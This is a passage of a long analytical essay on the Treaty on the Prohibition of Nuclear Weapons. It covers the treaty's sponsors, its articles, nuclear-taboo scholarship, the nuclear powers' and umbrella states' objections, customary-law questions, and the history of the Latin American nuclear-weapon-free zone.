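The 122 to 1 result looks close to unanimous because nearly all the opponents were absent. When the First Committee voted on a follow-up resolution later in 2017, the United Nations reported 118 votes for, 38 against and 11 abstentions. The number against was the same as a year earlier. Voting for the treaty text also did not oblige a state to join. Sweden and Switzerland both voted to adopt it, but neither had signed by March 2026.

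### The six sponsors and the campaign

Mexico, Austria, Brazil, Ireland, Nigeria and South Africa put forward the October 2016 resolution. Mexico, Brazil, Nigeria and South Africa belonged to regional nuclear-weapon-free zones, Austria had banned the weapons at home, and Ireland had never been in a nuclear alliance. None of the six needed to change its defence policy to support the treaty.

Austria did the most to turn discussion of nuclear weapons' consequences into a demand for new law, first through its pledge and then through working papers on the legal gap and on security from a humanitarian perspective. It also offered to host the first meeting of the treaty's parties. Mexico hosted the Nayarit conference and submitted a paper in 2016 proposing a prohibition. In January 2018 it became the fourth state to ratify the treaty.

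Ireland argued that the ban both complements and implements the NPT. Its view carried some weight because its proposals at the UN around 1960 had led to the NPT. Brazil suggested a "hybrid" in which governments would negotiate the ban at once and add protocols on destruction and verification later. Its ambassador, Antonio de Aguiar Patriota, offered the reassurance that states joining the ban would be "doubling up" on their existing promise never to acquire the weapons. Brazil signed the treaty on the first day but had still not ratified it by March 2026, a delay similar to its long wait under the Treaty of Tlatelolco.

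Nigeria said the treaty set standards for states with and without nuclear weapons. Later in 2017, Nigeria attacked a disarmament resolution for leaving out the treaty, though it had co-sponsored the previous year's version.

South Africa had a different kind of authority, as the only country to have built nuclear weapons and then dismantled them. Its delegate told the 2017 conference that her government had faced "incredible" pressure not to take part. South Africa has since worked to recruit other states to the treaty. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor's *South Africa* reports that the country hosted a seminar for 37 African states in 2023 with ICAN and the Red Cross, and that it calls the division between nuclear haves and have-nots "nuclear apartheid". ICAN's *TPNW First Review Conference* names a South African, Xolisa Mabhongo, as the designated president of the 2026 review conference.

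ICAN could not vote, so it lobbied the governments that could, supplied arguments and brought survivors of nuclear bombings and tests to speak to diplomats. At the closing session in 2017, its speaker, from the Marshall Islands, said that the United States had treated islanders as "guinea pigs" in its tests. Ecuador's delegate said that without civil society nobody would have been in the room. Such praise is common at closing sessions, but ICAN had been asking for a new legal framework since 2010, well before most governments. It won the Nobel Peace Prize in 2017.

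### What the treaty requires

The text is short. James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026) reproduces its twenty articles. Under article 1, members may "never under any circumstances":

- develop, test, make, acquire, possess or stockpile nuclear weapons or other nuclear explosive devices;
- transfer them to anyone, or receive them or control over them;
- use them or threaten to use them;
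- assist, encourage or induce anyone to do any of this, or seek or receive such help;
- allow anyone to station, install or deploy them on their territory.

The words "other nuclear explosive devices" prevent a repeat of the old quarrel over peaceful explosions. The ban on hosting nuclear weapons matches the one in the Latin American treaty.

The ban on threats is harder to interpret. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor reads it narrowly and found that no state's conduct in 2025 amounted to a threat, despite some aggressive rhetoric. On that reading, deterrence conflicts with the treaty mainly through the bans on possession and assistance. A broader reading could put all nine nuclear-armed states in constant conflict with the clause, because deterrence depends on an implied threat.

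The clause on assistance has the widest reach, because it covers help given "in any way" to "anyone". The Monitor counts 38 states whose conduct in 2025 was incompatible with it, including every umbrella state. This conduct includes joining in nuclear planning, supporting nuclear strike exercises and making key components. The treaty does not mention alliances, so an American ally could in theory join the treaty and stay in its alliance if it stopped helping with the nuclear part. The Netherlands told the conference that article 1 was incompatible with its commitments to NATO.

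The working group's list of possible elements included bans on transit and financing, and a definition of a nuclear weapon taken almost word for word from the Treaty of Tlatelolco, but none of these is in the final text. Argentina regretted the omission of transit, as it had in Mexico City fifty years earlier. Peru said it understood the clause on assistance to cover transit, but the text does not settle the point.

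Article 2 requires a state to declare, within 30 days of becoming bound, whether it has or ever had nuclear weapons and whether it hosts anyone else's. Article 3 requires it to keep its existing IAEA safeguards, and a state with no comprehensive agreement must bring one into force within 18 months. The treaty does not oblige ordinary members to adopt the Additional Protocol, a stronger agreement that helps inspectors look for undeclared activities, but a state that already has the protocol may not drop it. Sweden wanted the protocol to be the standard and said this would have made the treaty more credible.

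Article 4 allows a nuclear-armed state to join the treaty either after destroying its weapons or while it still has them. If it destroys them first, an international authority checks that it has permanently ended its nuclear weapons programme. If it joins with weapons, it must take them off operational status immediately, submit a plan within 60 days for destroying them, and finish by a deadline that the members set at their first meeting, in Vienna in 2022. The deadline is ten years, with a possible extension. A state that hosts an ally's weapons can also join before they are removed, but must have them removed within 90 days.

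By either route, the former nuclear power must accept safeguards that give credible assurance about undeclared material as well as declared stocks. This is stricter than what the treaty requires of most members, which is reasonable because a state that has built a bomb knows how to build another. But the treaty does not name the authority that would verify disarmament or explain how inspectors could examine warheads without learning how to make them. These are the hardest problems in nuclear disarmament, and the drafters left them for later. They would have found them very difficult to solve without the nuclear powers.

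Under article 5, members must make the prohibitions effective at home, with criminal penalties where appropriate.

Articles 6 and 7 deal with people and places already harmed by nuclear explosions. A member must give medical care, rehabilitation and psychological support to affected people under its jurisdiction, and must take steps to clean up contaminated land. This puts the first duty on the country where the victims live. Kazakhstan and Kiribati, for instance, have obligations towards people harmed by tests that the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom and the United States carried out. Other members in a position to help must do so, and a member that has used or tested nuclear weapons has a responsibility to assist. The countries that did nearly all the testing are not members, so that last responsibility does not yet bind them. Under the articles, governments do count victims and discuss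 funding, which the NPT never required of them.

Article 12 obliges every member to encourage other states to join, with the aim of including every state. The duty is there because supporters expect the treaty's influence to grow with its membership.

The treaty's rules for entry into force are as important as anything in article 1. It needed ratification by any 50 states. Honduras supplied the fiftieth ratification on 24 October 2020, and the treaty entered into force 90 days later. The 1996 test-ban treaty needs ratification by 44 named states and is still not in force because some of them have not ratified it. The drafters of 2017 left out any such requirement, having seen the Treaty of Tlatelolco need a waiver to get round a similar one.

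Members may not attach reservations to the treaty. They may leave if "extraordinary events" have put their supreme interests at risk, but they must give twelve months' notice, compared with three under the NPT. A state that is at war when the notice runs out stays bound until the war is over. This rule is meant to stop a government from leaving to get nuclear weapons for a war it is already fighting. It is doubtful that the rule would work, since the treaty provides no penalty.

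### The nuclear taboo

The idea that such a treaty could influence states outside it draws on research into why nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Nina Tannenwald, an American political scientist, gave the best-known account in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007).

The usual explanation for why leaders don't use nuclear weapons is that they fear retaliation. Tannenwald compared the decision to bomb Japan with the wars in Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf in 1991, when the United States had relatively little retaliation to fear because its opponents had no nuclear weapons. In 1945 American leaders treated the bomb largely as another weapon and hardly debated whether to use it. By 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, were complaining about a taboo on using it and discussing how to remove that taboo. By 1991 senior officials gave nuclear use little serious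 consideration.

Tannenwald uses "taboo" to mean a shared belief that using nuclear weapons first would be wrong, not just the fact that nobody has used them. The belief can restrain even a leader who does not hold it, because he expects allies and voters to punish him. A leader who shares the belief may never consider nuclear use a real option, whatever the military advantages.

Her explanation of the taboo's origins matters most for the ban. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), she traces it partly to anti-nuclear movements, non-nuclear states speaking at the UN, and Soviet diplomacy while the Soviet Union was behind in nuclear weapons. American officials resisted the taboo at first and later accepted it. If she is right, campaigners and weaker states have already helped restrain a superpower through a rule it never formally accepted.

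The taboo Tannenwald describes is about using nuclear weapons, though, and the prohibition treaty tries to go much further by extending the stigma to owning them. Tannenwald's cases offer no example of that. While the taboo was growing stronger, the nuclear powers built up their stocks to the peak of 1986. Governments evidently could regard nuclear use as unthinkable and still pay for the weapons, and many would say that they kept them to prevent their use.

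Scholars also disagree about how strong the taboo is. T. V. Paul, in *The Tradition of Non-Use of Nuclear Weapons* (2009), calls it a tradition instead, which leaders keep up largely for the sake of reputation and could abandon. Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino, in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017), surveyed Americans about a hypothetical war with Iran. Nearly 60 per cent approved of a nuclear strike on an Iranian city to save 20,000 American soldiers, even when told it would kill two million civilians. The result suggests that voters would not reliably punish a leader who broke the taboo, although it does not show what a president would decide.

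### From a legal text to fewer weapons

The supporters' theory has several steps, and the evidence for them is uneven.

The case for a ban starts with legal clarity. In 1996 the International Court of Justice advised that the use or threat of nuclear weapons would generally violate the law of armed conflict, but it could not decide whether this applied to a state whose survival was at stake. The treaty removes that possible exception for its members and leaves the law unchanged for other states. Setsuko Thurlow, a survivor of Hiroshima, told the 2017 conference that nuclear weapons "have always been immoral; now they are also illegal", but her claim about illegality was true only for states that joined.

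The law is then supposed to create stigma. Many governments in the 2016 working group wanted to make nuclear weapons disreputable rather than talk about reducing their role, which accepts that they have one. Malaysia's delegate said in 2017 that the treaty stigmatises the weapons rather than the states that have them. It isn't obvious that the weapons can be stigmatised separately from the states, because a government has a reason to act only if it faces disapproval itself. Showing that this step works would require finding officials or citizens outside the treaty who didn't already dislike the weapons and changed their view because of it.

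Umbrella states come next, and they are the most promising target. Some host the weapons, and others train with them or lend them legitimacy. Most are democracies, where members of parliament can ask why their country relies on weapons that most governments want to ban. American officials appear to have taken this seriously. Reif describes a paper that the US mission to NATO sent to allies in October 2016, urging them to vote against negotiations and "not to merely abstain". In it, the mission warned that efforts to delegitimise nuclear deterrence were at odds with NATO's basic policies. This is good evidence that Washington was worried, though what it feared may not happen.

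The first real test of domestic pressure on an umbrella state came in the Netherlands, where the lower house of parliament pressed the government to support the resolution. The government abstained, while nearly every other American ally voted no. It then took part in the negotiations and voted against the resulting treaty. Domestic pressure had brought the government into the negotiations but had not changed its alliance policy.

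Supporters also hope to make the weapons harder to finance. If banks and pension funds treat nuclear weapons as they treat other banned arms, the companies that build them may have to pay more to borrow. PAX, a Dutch peace organisation, asked the working group for explicit language on financing, but the drafters did not include it. Restrictions on financing now depend on members reading the ban on assistance to cover loans and investments, and on financial firms elsewhere choosing to follow. It is much easier to document that a bank sold its shares than to show that the sale made a missile programme more expensive, because another lender may provide the money.

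These arguments all involve public opinion. Supporters expect a clear legal rule to give campaigners a simpler message and voters a standard for judging their governments. That would matter only if voters cared enough to reward or punish politicians over it, and a poll showing general support for a ban would not show that they do.

The last step in the argument is pressure on the nuclear-armed states. The Monitor lists among its key findings that every non-nuclear-armed state that joins "strengthens political pressure for nuclear disarmament". This is better read as a statement of the theory than as a result, since Austria's foreign ministry funds the Monitor and ICAN staff contribute to it. Pressure also has to reach someone who can act on it. Campaigners can lobby legislators in Washington, London or Paris, but they have far less access to decision-makers in Moscow, Beijing or Pyongyang.

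South Africa is the only country to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself, and it did so more than 25 years before the treaty. Its leaders wanted to end the country's isolation, which fits the theory that lost standing can lead a government to disarm. They also faced fewer military threats as the Cold War ended and Cuban troops left Angola, and they knew they would soon hand over power. It is hard to say how much the wish for acceptance would have achieved without those changes.

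## The nuclear powers' case against the ban

The nuclear powers think that states generally disarm when the threats around them recede, and South Africa's disarmament fits that argument about as well as it fits the campaigners'. American and Soviet stocks also fell fastest when the Cold War was ending and neither government much feared an attack by the other. On this view, governments keep nuclear weapons out of fear, and a treaty that outlaws the weapons without reducing the fear will not change Russian or Chinese policy. It could still do harm, because its moral pressure falls most heavily on democracies and their allies.

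### Where the five agree and where they differ

On 7 July 2017, the day the conference adopted the treaty, the United States, the United Kingdom and France said in a joint statement that they "do not intend to sign, ratify or ever become party to it" (American Society of International Law, *United Nations Conference Adopts Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons*, 2017). According to Sanders-Zakre's *Nuclear Weapons Ban Treaty Adopted* (2017), they also called it a "purported ban" that would not eliminate one weapon, because it failed to address the security concerns that make deterrence necessary. "Ever" went further than their argument required, since a government that thinks the time is wrong for a ban could promise to reconsider it later.

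Russia and China joined the United States, Britain and France in opposing the ban in the *P5 Joint Statement on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, published by the UK government in October 2018. (The P5 are the permanent members of the Security Council, which are also the NPT's five nuclear-weapon states.) They said that the ban ignores regional security problems, does nothing to increase trust, divides the bodies that work on disarmament and risks undermining the NPT. They preferred a gradual process that takes account of international security, and credited it with the deep cuts already made in the world's nuclear stocks.

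The nuclear powers sound less alike when they speak separately. Reif reports that when the First Committee voted in October 2016, a French ambassador speaking for France, Britain and the United States said a ban would "distract attention" from more practical steps. Vladimir Yermakov of the Russian foreign ministry called it "catastrophic" and "treacherous" and said it would throw the world into chaos.

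China has been the mildest critic of the treaty among the nuclear powers. It abstained in that vote, and although it boycotted the negotiations and signed the 2018 statement, it said on Twitter in October 2020 that its support for complete prohibition was fundamentally in line with the treaty's purposes (Kimball, *Ban Treaty Set to Enter Into Force*, 2020). *Positions and views of the Government of China* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2025) repeats China's policy of never using nuclear weapons first and criticises nuclear powers that share weapons with allies or extend deterrence to them. China can take this position more easily than the United States can because it has no allies under a nuclear umbrella. Despite its stated support for prohibition, China is enlarging its arsenal.

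France, the United Kingdom and the United States have responded by blaming China and Russia. In *Explanation of vote* (2025), which France delivered at the First Committee on behalf of all three, they criticized one nuclear-weapon state's "significant and opaque build-up" (China) and another's nuclear rhetoric in a war of aggression (Russia). They do not view the ban as an effective disarmament measure. In a separate explanation, the United States added that there was no shortage of disarmament conferences, working groups or joint statements, and that China and Russia were the obstacle.

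### Deterrence and the right conditions

Christopher Ford, who ran policy on weapons of mass destruction at the US National Security Council, gave the fullest American case against the ban in August 2017. In *Responding to the “Ban”* (Ford 2017), he credited nuclear deterrence with preventing war between the great powers for decades and with stopping countries from changing borders by force in Europe and Asia. He argued that if the ban discredited American guarantees to allies, it would make aggression more likely and so raise the risk of nuclear war.

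Hajnoczi, the Austrian ambassador, had already replied to this in October 2016. If nuclear deterrence were indispensable to national security, he said, more states could feel the need to acquire the weapons. He also said that nobody could contain the effects of a nuclear explosion, whether deliberate or accidental, and that they would also affect the country that used the weapon.

The great powers have not fought one another directly since 1945, as deterrence theory predicts, but luck or fear after two world wars could also explain this. Supporters and critics of deterrence can both cite the Cuban missile crisis, because the superpowers backed down but came close to not doing so. Ford's claim about borders is also too broad, because Russia had seized Crimea three years before he spoke. He could answer that Ukraine had no nuclear guarantee and that Russia has not invaded any NATO member, and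 the ban states have no easy reply to that. But a good record over 80 years is weak evidence about the chance of a single failure, which could kill millions of people.

The three Western nuclear powers also claim that guarantees to allies have helped to prevent proliferation, because a protected country has less need of its own bomb. Some recent evidence supports this. The Nuclear Weapons Ban Monitor, which is critical of deterrence, reports that talk of acquiring nuclear weapons intensified in Germany, Japan, Poland and South Korea in 2025 and early 2026. All four rely on American nuclear protection. If doubts about that protection drove the talk, weakening the protection further would be risky. Hajnoczi's supporters could equally say that these countries learned from the United States that safety requires nuclear weapons.

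One weakness of the argument about conditions is that the nuclear powers decide for themselves when conditions are right, so a government can use it indefinitely. In September 2017 NATO repeated its members' regret that conditions for disarmament "are not favourable today", and few people would say they have improved since. Disarmament can also improve conditions. The 1987 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union gave up their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles was partly a product of better relations, but it also improved them.

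Robert Wood, the US ambassador, told the First Committee in 2016 that instead of a ban, his government was ready for further cuts with Russia and for a treaty to end production of fissile material, the uranium and plutonium used in bombs. He said others were unwilling and a ban would not change that. Matthew Harries, then managing editor of the journal *Survival*, worried that the ban would draw attention away from such efforts. *The Real Problem With a Nuclear Ban Treaty* (Harries 2017) lists the test-ban treaty and the fissile material treaty among those likely to suffer. This is doubtful, because by the Western three's own account, two states had blocked talks on fissile material for decades, so the ban could hardly have drawn attention from a negotiation that had not begun.

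### Verification

Ford objected that the ban leaves the verification of disarmament to later decisions, which he called "magical thinking". He also objected that it lets most members keep the older standard of IAEA safeguards, a 1972 model that did not stop Iraq from hiding a weapons programme. He found it appalling that the negotiators had not required the Additional Protocol.

He was right that the treaty contains no working system for verifying disarmament. In the week the treaty's first review conference opened, Arete News' *Nuclear weapons ban faces first test of progress amid rising risks* (2026) reported that governments were still looking for a way to verify disarmament. The ban states can fairly reply that the countries best able to design such a system stayed away from the talks.

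Ford overstated his case on safeguards, because neither the ban nor the NPT requires the Additional Protocol. Brazil opposed making a voluntary agreement compulsory, according to Sanders-Zakre. The ban does prohibit states from dropping the protocol, which is a modest advance on the NPT. The five were correct in 2018 that the ban falls short of "the highest standards of non-proliferation", but the NPT, which they prefer, also falls short of them.

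Ford's narrower objection, that article 1 would stop a nuclear-armed member from helping to remove and dismantle another country's weapons, deserves more attention. Helping to dismantle them seems to be allowed, since the treaty forbids assistance only with prohibited acts. But article 1 would not let a member receive another country's warheads, as Russia did in the 1990s when Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus sent it the Soviet warheads on their territory.

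Ford also attacked the rule that can keep a member in the treaty during a war. Under that rule, a country facing an overwhelming conventional attack could not lawfully turn to nuclear weapons, whether its own or an ally's, which Ford said could amount to "national suicide". A small country next to a large one could face such an attack, but few such countries could build a bomb during an invasion, so losing an ally's nuclear protection is the more practical worry.

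### Pressure on open societies

Harries argued that the ban was, intentionally or not, an attack on the nuclear-armed democracies and their allies that benefited Russia and China almost exclusively. Activists might persuade a European parliament to send American bombs home or not to replace the aircraft that carry them, and they might make Britain hesitate over new submarines, but no comparable movement would press the Russian or Chinese government. Harries thought the ban might also be useless and bad for the NPT, but he did not rest his case on either point.

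The Monitor's figures support him. Of the 33 umbrella states, 32 rely on the United States and only Belarus relies on Russia. The ban on assisting with nuclear weapons therefore applies to many US alliances, one Russian alliance and no Chinese ones.

Some ban supporters reply that restraint by the democracies would encourage restraint elsewhere. Harries rejected this, arguing that Russia and China arm mainly because of American conventional strength, which the ban would leave intact. A better reply is that governments can care about their standing abroad even when voters cannot remove them. China's mild language suggests that it values its reputation among states that support the ban. Kazakhstan has joined the treaty and Kyrgyzstan signed it in September 2025, though both belong to a Russian-led military alliance. But China's concern for its reputation has so far affected its statements more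 than its weapons, and neither Central Asian country was hosting Russian warheads.

Harries added that if he were a Russian policymaker, he would privately cheer on the ban movement while publicly scorning it. That would explain Yermakov's outburst, but it would also explain almost anything else a Russian official said, so it can't count as evidence. Harries's main point, which does not depend on this speculation, is that even a ban that succeeded everywhere activists can operate would leave the Russian, Chinese and North Korean arsenals in place.

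### Why the umbrella states stay out

The ban is difficult for allies of the United States partly because of what their armed forces do each year. The Monitor's list of conduct that conflicts with the ban on assistance includes nuclear planning, strike exercises, component production, endorsement of doctrines that support possession, logistical or technical support for nuclear forces, and financing of the nuclear-arms industry.

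Hosting breaks a separate prohibition. The Monitor counts Belarus, Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Türkiye and the United Kingdom as hosts of foreign weapons.

Germany would have to change most, because it hosts American bombs and keeps aircraft and crews to deliver them in a war. To join the ban, it would have to remove the bombs, end that role and leave NATO's nuclear planning, while every other ally carried on. It would also be breaking with the NATO members' 2017 declaration that "as long as nuclear weapons exist, NATO will remain a nuclear alliance".

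Australia hosts no nuclear bombs. Its ambassador, John Quinn, told the First Committee in 2016 that a ban would not change the realities of a nuclear-armed North Korea or of tension among the major powers. Australia also runs a base jointly with the United States at Pine Gap, in the central desert, which receives data from American satellites, including warnings of missile launches. On a strict reading, running the base could violate the treaty's ban on helping with nuclear war planning "in any way".

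Japan is in the most uncomfortable position, because it is the only country to have suffered nuclear attack and also relies on nuclear protection. The Japan Times (2015) reported that Japan decided in March 2015 not to support Austria's paper calling for a ban, after the United States had urged it not to. The Korea Times' *US pressuring S. Korea, other allies to vote against ban* (2016) relayed a report that Washington was pressing Japan, South Korea and NATO members before the vote that October. Kyodo News' *U.S. Urges Japan Not to Join Nuclear Ban Treaty Meeting* (2021) cited American government sources as saying that Washington had urged Japan not even to observe the first meeting of the treaty's parties. American pressure only partly explains Japan's position, since Japan has China, Russia and North Korea as neighbours and would have reason to want protection anyway.

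As an alternative to the ban, Japan sponsors a yearly UN resolution on eliminating nuclear weapons through smaller steps. In 2026 the First Committee approved it by 150 votes to 7, with 25 abstentions. UA.News' *UN Committee Backs Japan’s Nuclear Disarmament Resolution* (2026) reports that China and Russia voted against it and the United States and France abstained. So four of the five nuclear-weapon states did not support even a gradual alternative drafted by an American ally.

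PAX's *NATO and a nuclear ban* (2016) argued that states that joined a ban could still take part in military alliances and general defence operations. The Philippines and Thailand, for example, have both joined the treaty and have defence ties with the United States, though neither takes part in planning for nuclear war. Rejecting an ally's nuclear policy can still damage an alliance. The United States suspended its defence commitment to New Zealand in 1986 after New Zealand refused entry to ships that might carry nuclear weapons.

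The same worry kept some countries without a nuclear guarantee out of the treaty. According to Chatham House (2021), several of NATO's partner countries joined, while others stayed out, often citing their security and their cooperation with NATO. Sweden never signed the ban and, feeling more threatened, moved towards nuclear protection by joining NATO in 2024, as the nuclear powers' theory would predict.

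### Non-parties and persistent objectors

The nuclear powers say, correctly, that the treaty places no obligation on them. Under the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, a treaty creates neither duties nor rights for a state without that state's consent, which prevents any group of governments from making laws for the rest.

Customary law can bind a state even if it has not joined a treaty. A customary rule exists when states generally follow it because they believe the law requires it, a belief lawyers call *opinio juris*. In the 1969 North Sea Continental Shelf cases, the International Court of Justice accepted that a treaty rule can become custom. But it required extensive and virtually uniform practice, including by the states whose interests the rule specially affects.

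Ford argued that the states whose practice and beliefs matter here had consistently opposed any rule against possessing nuclear weapons. Ban supporters can dispute which states count as specially affected, since a country whose people live with fallout from another state's tests has a good claim to be one. Even so, nine nuclear-armed states and 33 that rely on an ally's nuclear weapons represent a great deal of practice against such a rule. In its 1996 opinion, the International Court of Justice treated continuing adherence to deterrence as an obstacle to a customary ban on using the weapons, and a customary ban on possessing them is even further from being established.

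Ford also made a poor legal argument, that the treaty undermined its own norm because a country could join while still holding weapons and destroy them later. The Chemical Weapons Convention also lets countries join with declared stocks and sets deadlines for destroying them, and nobody concludes that it permits chemical weapons.

Even if a customary ban did form, the nuclear powers would have a second defence. A state that openly and consistently objects to a rule while it is developing, known as a persistent objector, is generally not bound by it. In a 1951 dispute over fishing waters, Britain claimed that custom limited the line a country could draw across the mouth of a bay to ten miles. The International Court of Justice replied that such a rule could not apply to Norway, which had always opposed it.

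A persistent objector must state its objection openly and keep repeating it, because others may take silence for acceptance. This explains why official statements on the ban are so repetitive. Repeating the objection takes almost no effort and could help these states in a future court case. NATO's members rejected any claim that the treaty contributes to customary law in 2017, and the five nuclear-weapon states did so in 2018. India, which is outside both groups, made the same objection in October 2018, according to the United Nations. France, the United Kingdom and the United States repeated theirs in October 2025.

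Many lawyers think a state cannot use persistent objection to escape the few rules that allow no exceptions, such as the bans on slavery and genocide. Apartheid South Africa could not exempt itself from the rule against racial discrimination by objecting to it. A ban on possessing nuclear weapons would need far wider acceptance to become one of these rules.

### The 2016 paper and the 2020 letter

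The US mission to NATO sent allies a paper on 17 October 2016 that described the ban's legal reach more cautiously than American officials later did in public. The mission urged a no vote and asked allies and partners to stay out of the negotiations if they went ahead, according to ICAN (2016). A reader's comment on Arms Control Law's *U.S. Pressured NATO States to Vote No to the Ban Treaty* (2016) quotes the paper's warning that a treaty with the proposed elements "could impact non-parties as well as parties", even before it entered into force.

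This is consistent with the rule on non-parties, because the United States would have no new duty but could lose the use of an ally's port or the help of its staff officers. The claim about timing refers to another rule of treaty law, under which a state that has signed but not ratified must not defeat the treaty's purpose. An ally might therefore have to reconsider nuclear planning as soon as it signed. The officials were also responding to the working group's list of possible provisions, which included a ban on transit. Cuba and Iran supported that ban in the 2017 talks, but Brazil and Mexico opposed it, so one of the larger military effects never arose.

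Four years later, the United States wrote to countries that had already ratified the treaty, which then had 47 of the 50 ratifications it needed. In the letter, which the Associated Press obtained, American officials acknowledged each state's sovereign right to join but wrote that "you have made a strategic error and should withdraw your instrument of ratification". *U.S. urges countries to withdraw from U.N. treaty banning nuclear weapons* (Los Angeles Times, 2020) reports that they also claimed the five original nuclear powers and NATO "stand unified" in opposition. China published its friendlier message within days. None of the 47 withdrew, and the treaty reached 50 ratifications that month.

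Beatrice Fihn, who then led ICAN, said the letter showed "increasing nervousness, and maybe straightforward panic". She also accused the United States of telling countries to violate their duty to promote the treaty. That accusation went too far, because the duty was not yet in force. More broadly, she argued, as campaigners have since 2016, that a superpower would not work so hard against a treaty that will have no effect.

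Harries answers that the ban's critics are measuring two things, since the ban can fail to remove any weapons and still make American alliances harder to run. This is consistent, and it fits well with the 2016 paper, which went to allies and dealt largely with alliance operations. But it concedes part of the campaigners' case, because a treaty that worries Washington by threatening to change allied policy has some effect. Harries also thought that the United States had probably erred in reacting with such hostility to the earlier humanitarian conferences, the first two of which it boycotted, because this increased the frustration of countries with legitimate concerns.

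His answer explains the 2020 letter less well. No umbrella state had ratified the treaty, so withdrawals by the countries that had would have done little for nuclear planning in NATO or East Asia. American officials said they objected because the treaty would damage verification and the NPT. They may also have wanted to delay its entry into force or keep an unwelcome norm from spreading. Whatever the motive, sending a letter took little effort, and governments often lobby against symbolic resolutions.

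The two documents are therefore fair evidence that American officials expected the ban to harm US interests, most clearly in their alliances, but poor evidence that it would lead any state to disarm. Officials can misjudge a threat, and the pressure they feared in 2016 was on allies to stop helping with American nuclear weapons. Allies could do so without the United States reducing its arsenal.

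## Whether the Latin American zone held

As far as anyone knows, no member of the Latin American zone has built a nuclear weapon, and no outside power has based one there since the treaty took effect. The zone's supporters point to this record, but it is hard to tell how much of it is due to the treaty. The two countries most able to build a bomb were not fully bound by the treaty until 1994, and Britain took nuclear weapons to the South Atlantic during the 1982 Falklands War.

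### Argentina and Brazil

Argentina and Brazil both began nuclear programmes in the early 1950s and later had American help, according to *Tlatelolco Tested* (Musto, 2015), a history based on OPANAL's archives. Argentina built Latin America's first research reactor in 1958 and opened a nuclear power station in 1974. The next year Brazil agreed to buy West German nuclear technology, in a deal that was to be the largest such transfer yet to a developing country. Around the same time Brazil's armed forces secretly started a second programme, apparently aimed at making a nuclear explosive. The public learned of it only in 1986.

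OPANAL could do little about any of this. Héctor Gros Espiell, its secretary-general from 1973 to 1981, lobbied both governments. He came closest to succeeding in November 1977, when Argentina's military rulers, under American pressure over human rights, publicly promised to ratify the treaty, but Argentina took another 16 years to do so. OPANAL also had trouble running itself, and in 1975 only Mexico and Venezuela had paid their dues in full. In Brazil's first remarks to the General Conference that year, its observer defended the right of a Brazilian member of parliament to call for nuclear weapons.

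Brazil even benefited from its partial commitment to the Latin American treaty. Musto found that Brazil cited its ties to that treaty when other governments criticised it for refusing to sign the NPT, although none of the Latin American treaty's duties applied to Brazil yet. In those years the zone may have done more to protect Brazil's nuclear programme than to limit it.

In late 1983 Argentina announced that it could enrich uranium, which surprised Western intelligence agencies. Brazilian officials came to believe that Argentina might have a nuclear explosive within a few years. This could easily have started an arms race, but relations between the two countries were already improving. The improvement began while both were still under military rule, so democracy can't explain how it started. They had signed an agreement on peaceful nuclear cooperation in 1980, and Brazil had secretly helped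 Argentina during the Falklands war.

The return to civilian rule helps to explain how far the thaw between Argentina and Brazil went. Raúl Alfonsín became Argentina's president in December 1983 and José Sarney became Brazil's in 1985. Each invited the other to see enrichment plants that their predecessors had kept secret. In 1990 Sarney's successor, Fernando Collor, publicly closed a deep shaft that the Brazilian military had apparently dug for a nuclear test. That November the two governments renounced all nuclear explosions, including the peaceful kind they had long defended.

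In 1991 Brazil and Argentina set up a joint inspectorate, the Brazilian-Argentine Agency for Accounting and Control of Nuclear Materials (ABACC). Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so each government sees for itself what its old rival is doing, through people who have run similar plants. In December 1991 both countries and ABACC signed a further agreement with the IAEA that brought in outside inspectors as well. This guards against the risk that two friendly governments could in principle agree to overlook each other's secrets.

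The treaty also had to change. In August 1992 OPANAL's members amended the articles on control. The main effect was that only the IAEA could carry out special inspections, which OPANAL's Council could previously arrange. This suited Argentina and Brazil, which worried about protecting industrial secrets. FAS's *Argentina* dates the Argentine Senate's approval of the treaty to 24 March 1993. The treaty came into force in January 1994 for Argentina and, on the same day, for Chile, which had also ratified years earlier without a waiver. It came into force for Brazil in May.

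In its 2025 contribution to the study that the UN General Assembly ordered, Brazil says the regional treaty's rule on peaceful use influenced the agreement that created ABACC. That is plausible, but governments tend to speak well of treaties they have joined. The order in which Argentina and Brazil joined the regional treaty and the NPT is better evidence of the zone's influence. Argentina entered the zone one year before it acceded to the NPT, and Brazil four years before. Both had long attacked the NPT's unequal terms. The regional treaty has the same rules for all its parties, so the two countries could bind themselves to renounce nuclear weapons without first accepting the NPT's terms.

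Musto sees another contribution in OPANAL's meetings, where Argentina and Brazil began to support each other's proposals after the Falklands war. He also says that OPANAL was not responsible for their reconciliation. Consistent with this, the two governments had stopped seriously fearing each other before they joined the zone, and they would probably have created ABACC without it. Membership made it harder for later governments to change course, since they would have to explain to the whole region why they were leaving the treaty. ABACC now sends both countries' six-monthly declarations to OPANAL.

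Cuba was the last country to join, signing the treaty in 1995 and ratifying it in October 2002, forty years after the missile crisis. By then the Soviet Union had been gone for more than a decade and nobody was offering Cuba missiles, so it gave up little by joining. But while Cuba remains a party, no future government there could lawfully host nuclear weapons as Cuba did in 1962. Cuba's ratification also extended the zone far out to sea, where the outside powers have never wanted it to apply.

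### What the powers attached to their promises

In its contribution to the study for the UN General Assembly, OPANAL objects to interpretative declarations by four of the five nuclear-weapon states, but does not complain about China's ratification. It says that some declarations refuse to recognise the zone's area, some set conditions about aggression involving third countries, and some act as reservations in practice.

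The declarations differ quite a lot:

- Britain, in 1969, kept the right to reconsider its promise if a member committed aggression with the support of a nuclear-weapon state.
- The United States, in 1971, took the view that a member making such an attack would be breaking its own duties under the treaty. It also declared that the treaty left members free to allow transit.
- France, in 1974, stated that its promise would not limit its right of self-defence.
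- The Soviet Union, in 1979, attached a condition about aggression much like Britain's, but it opposed transit as contrary to the treaty's aims.

The condition about aggression is fairly narrow, since it applies only if a member launches an attack with a nuclear power's backing, and most members have never come close to doing that. France's wording is much broader, because a government at war decides for itself, at least at first, what self-defence requires. The American point about transit did not weaken the treaty, since the drafters had let each member decide on transit.

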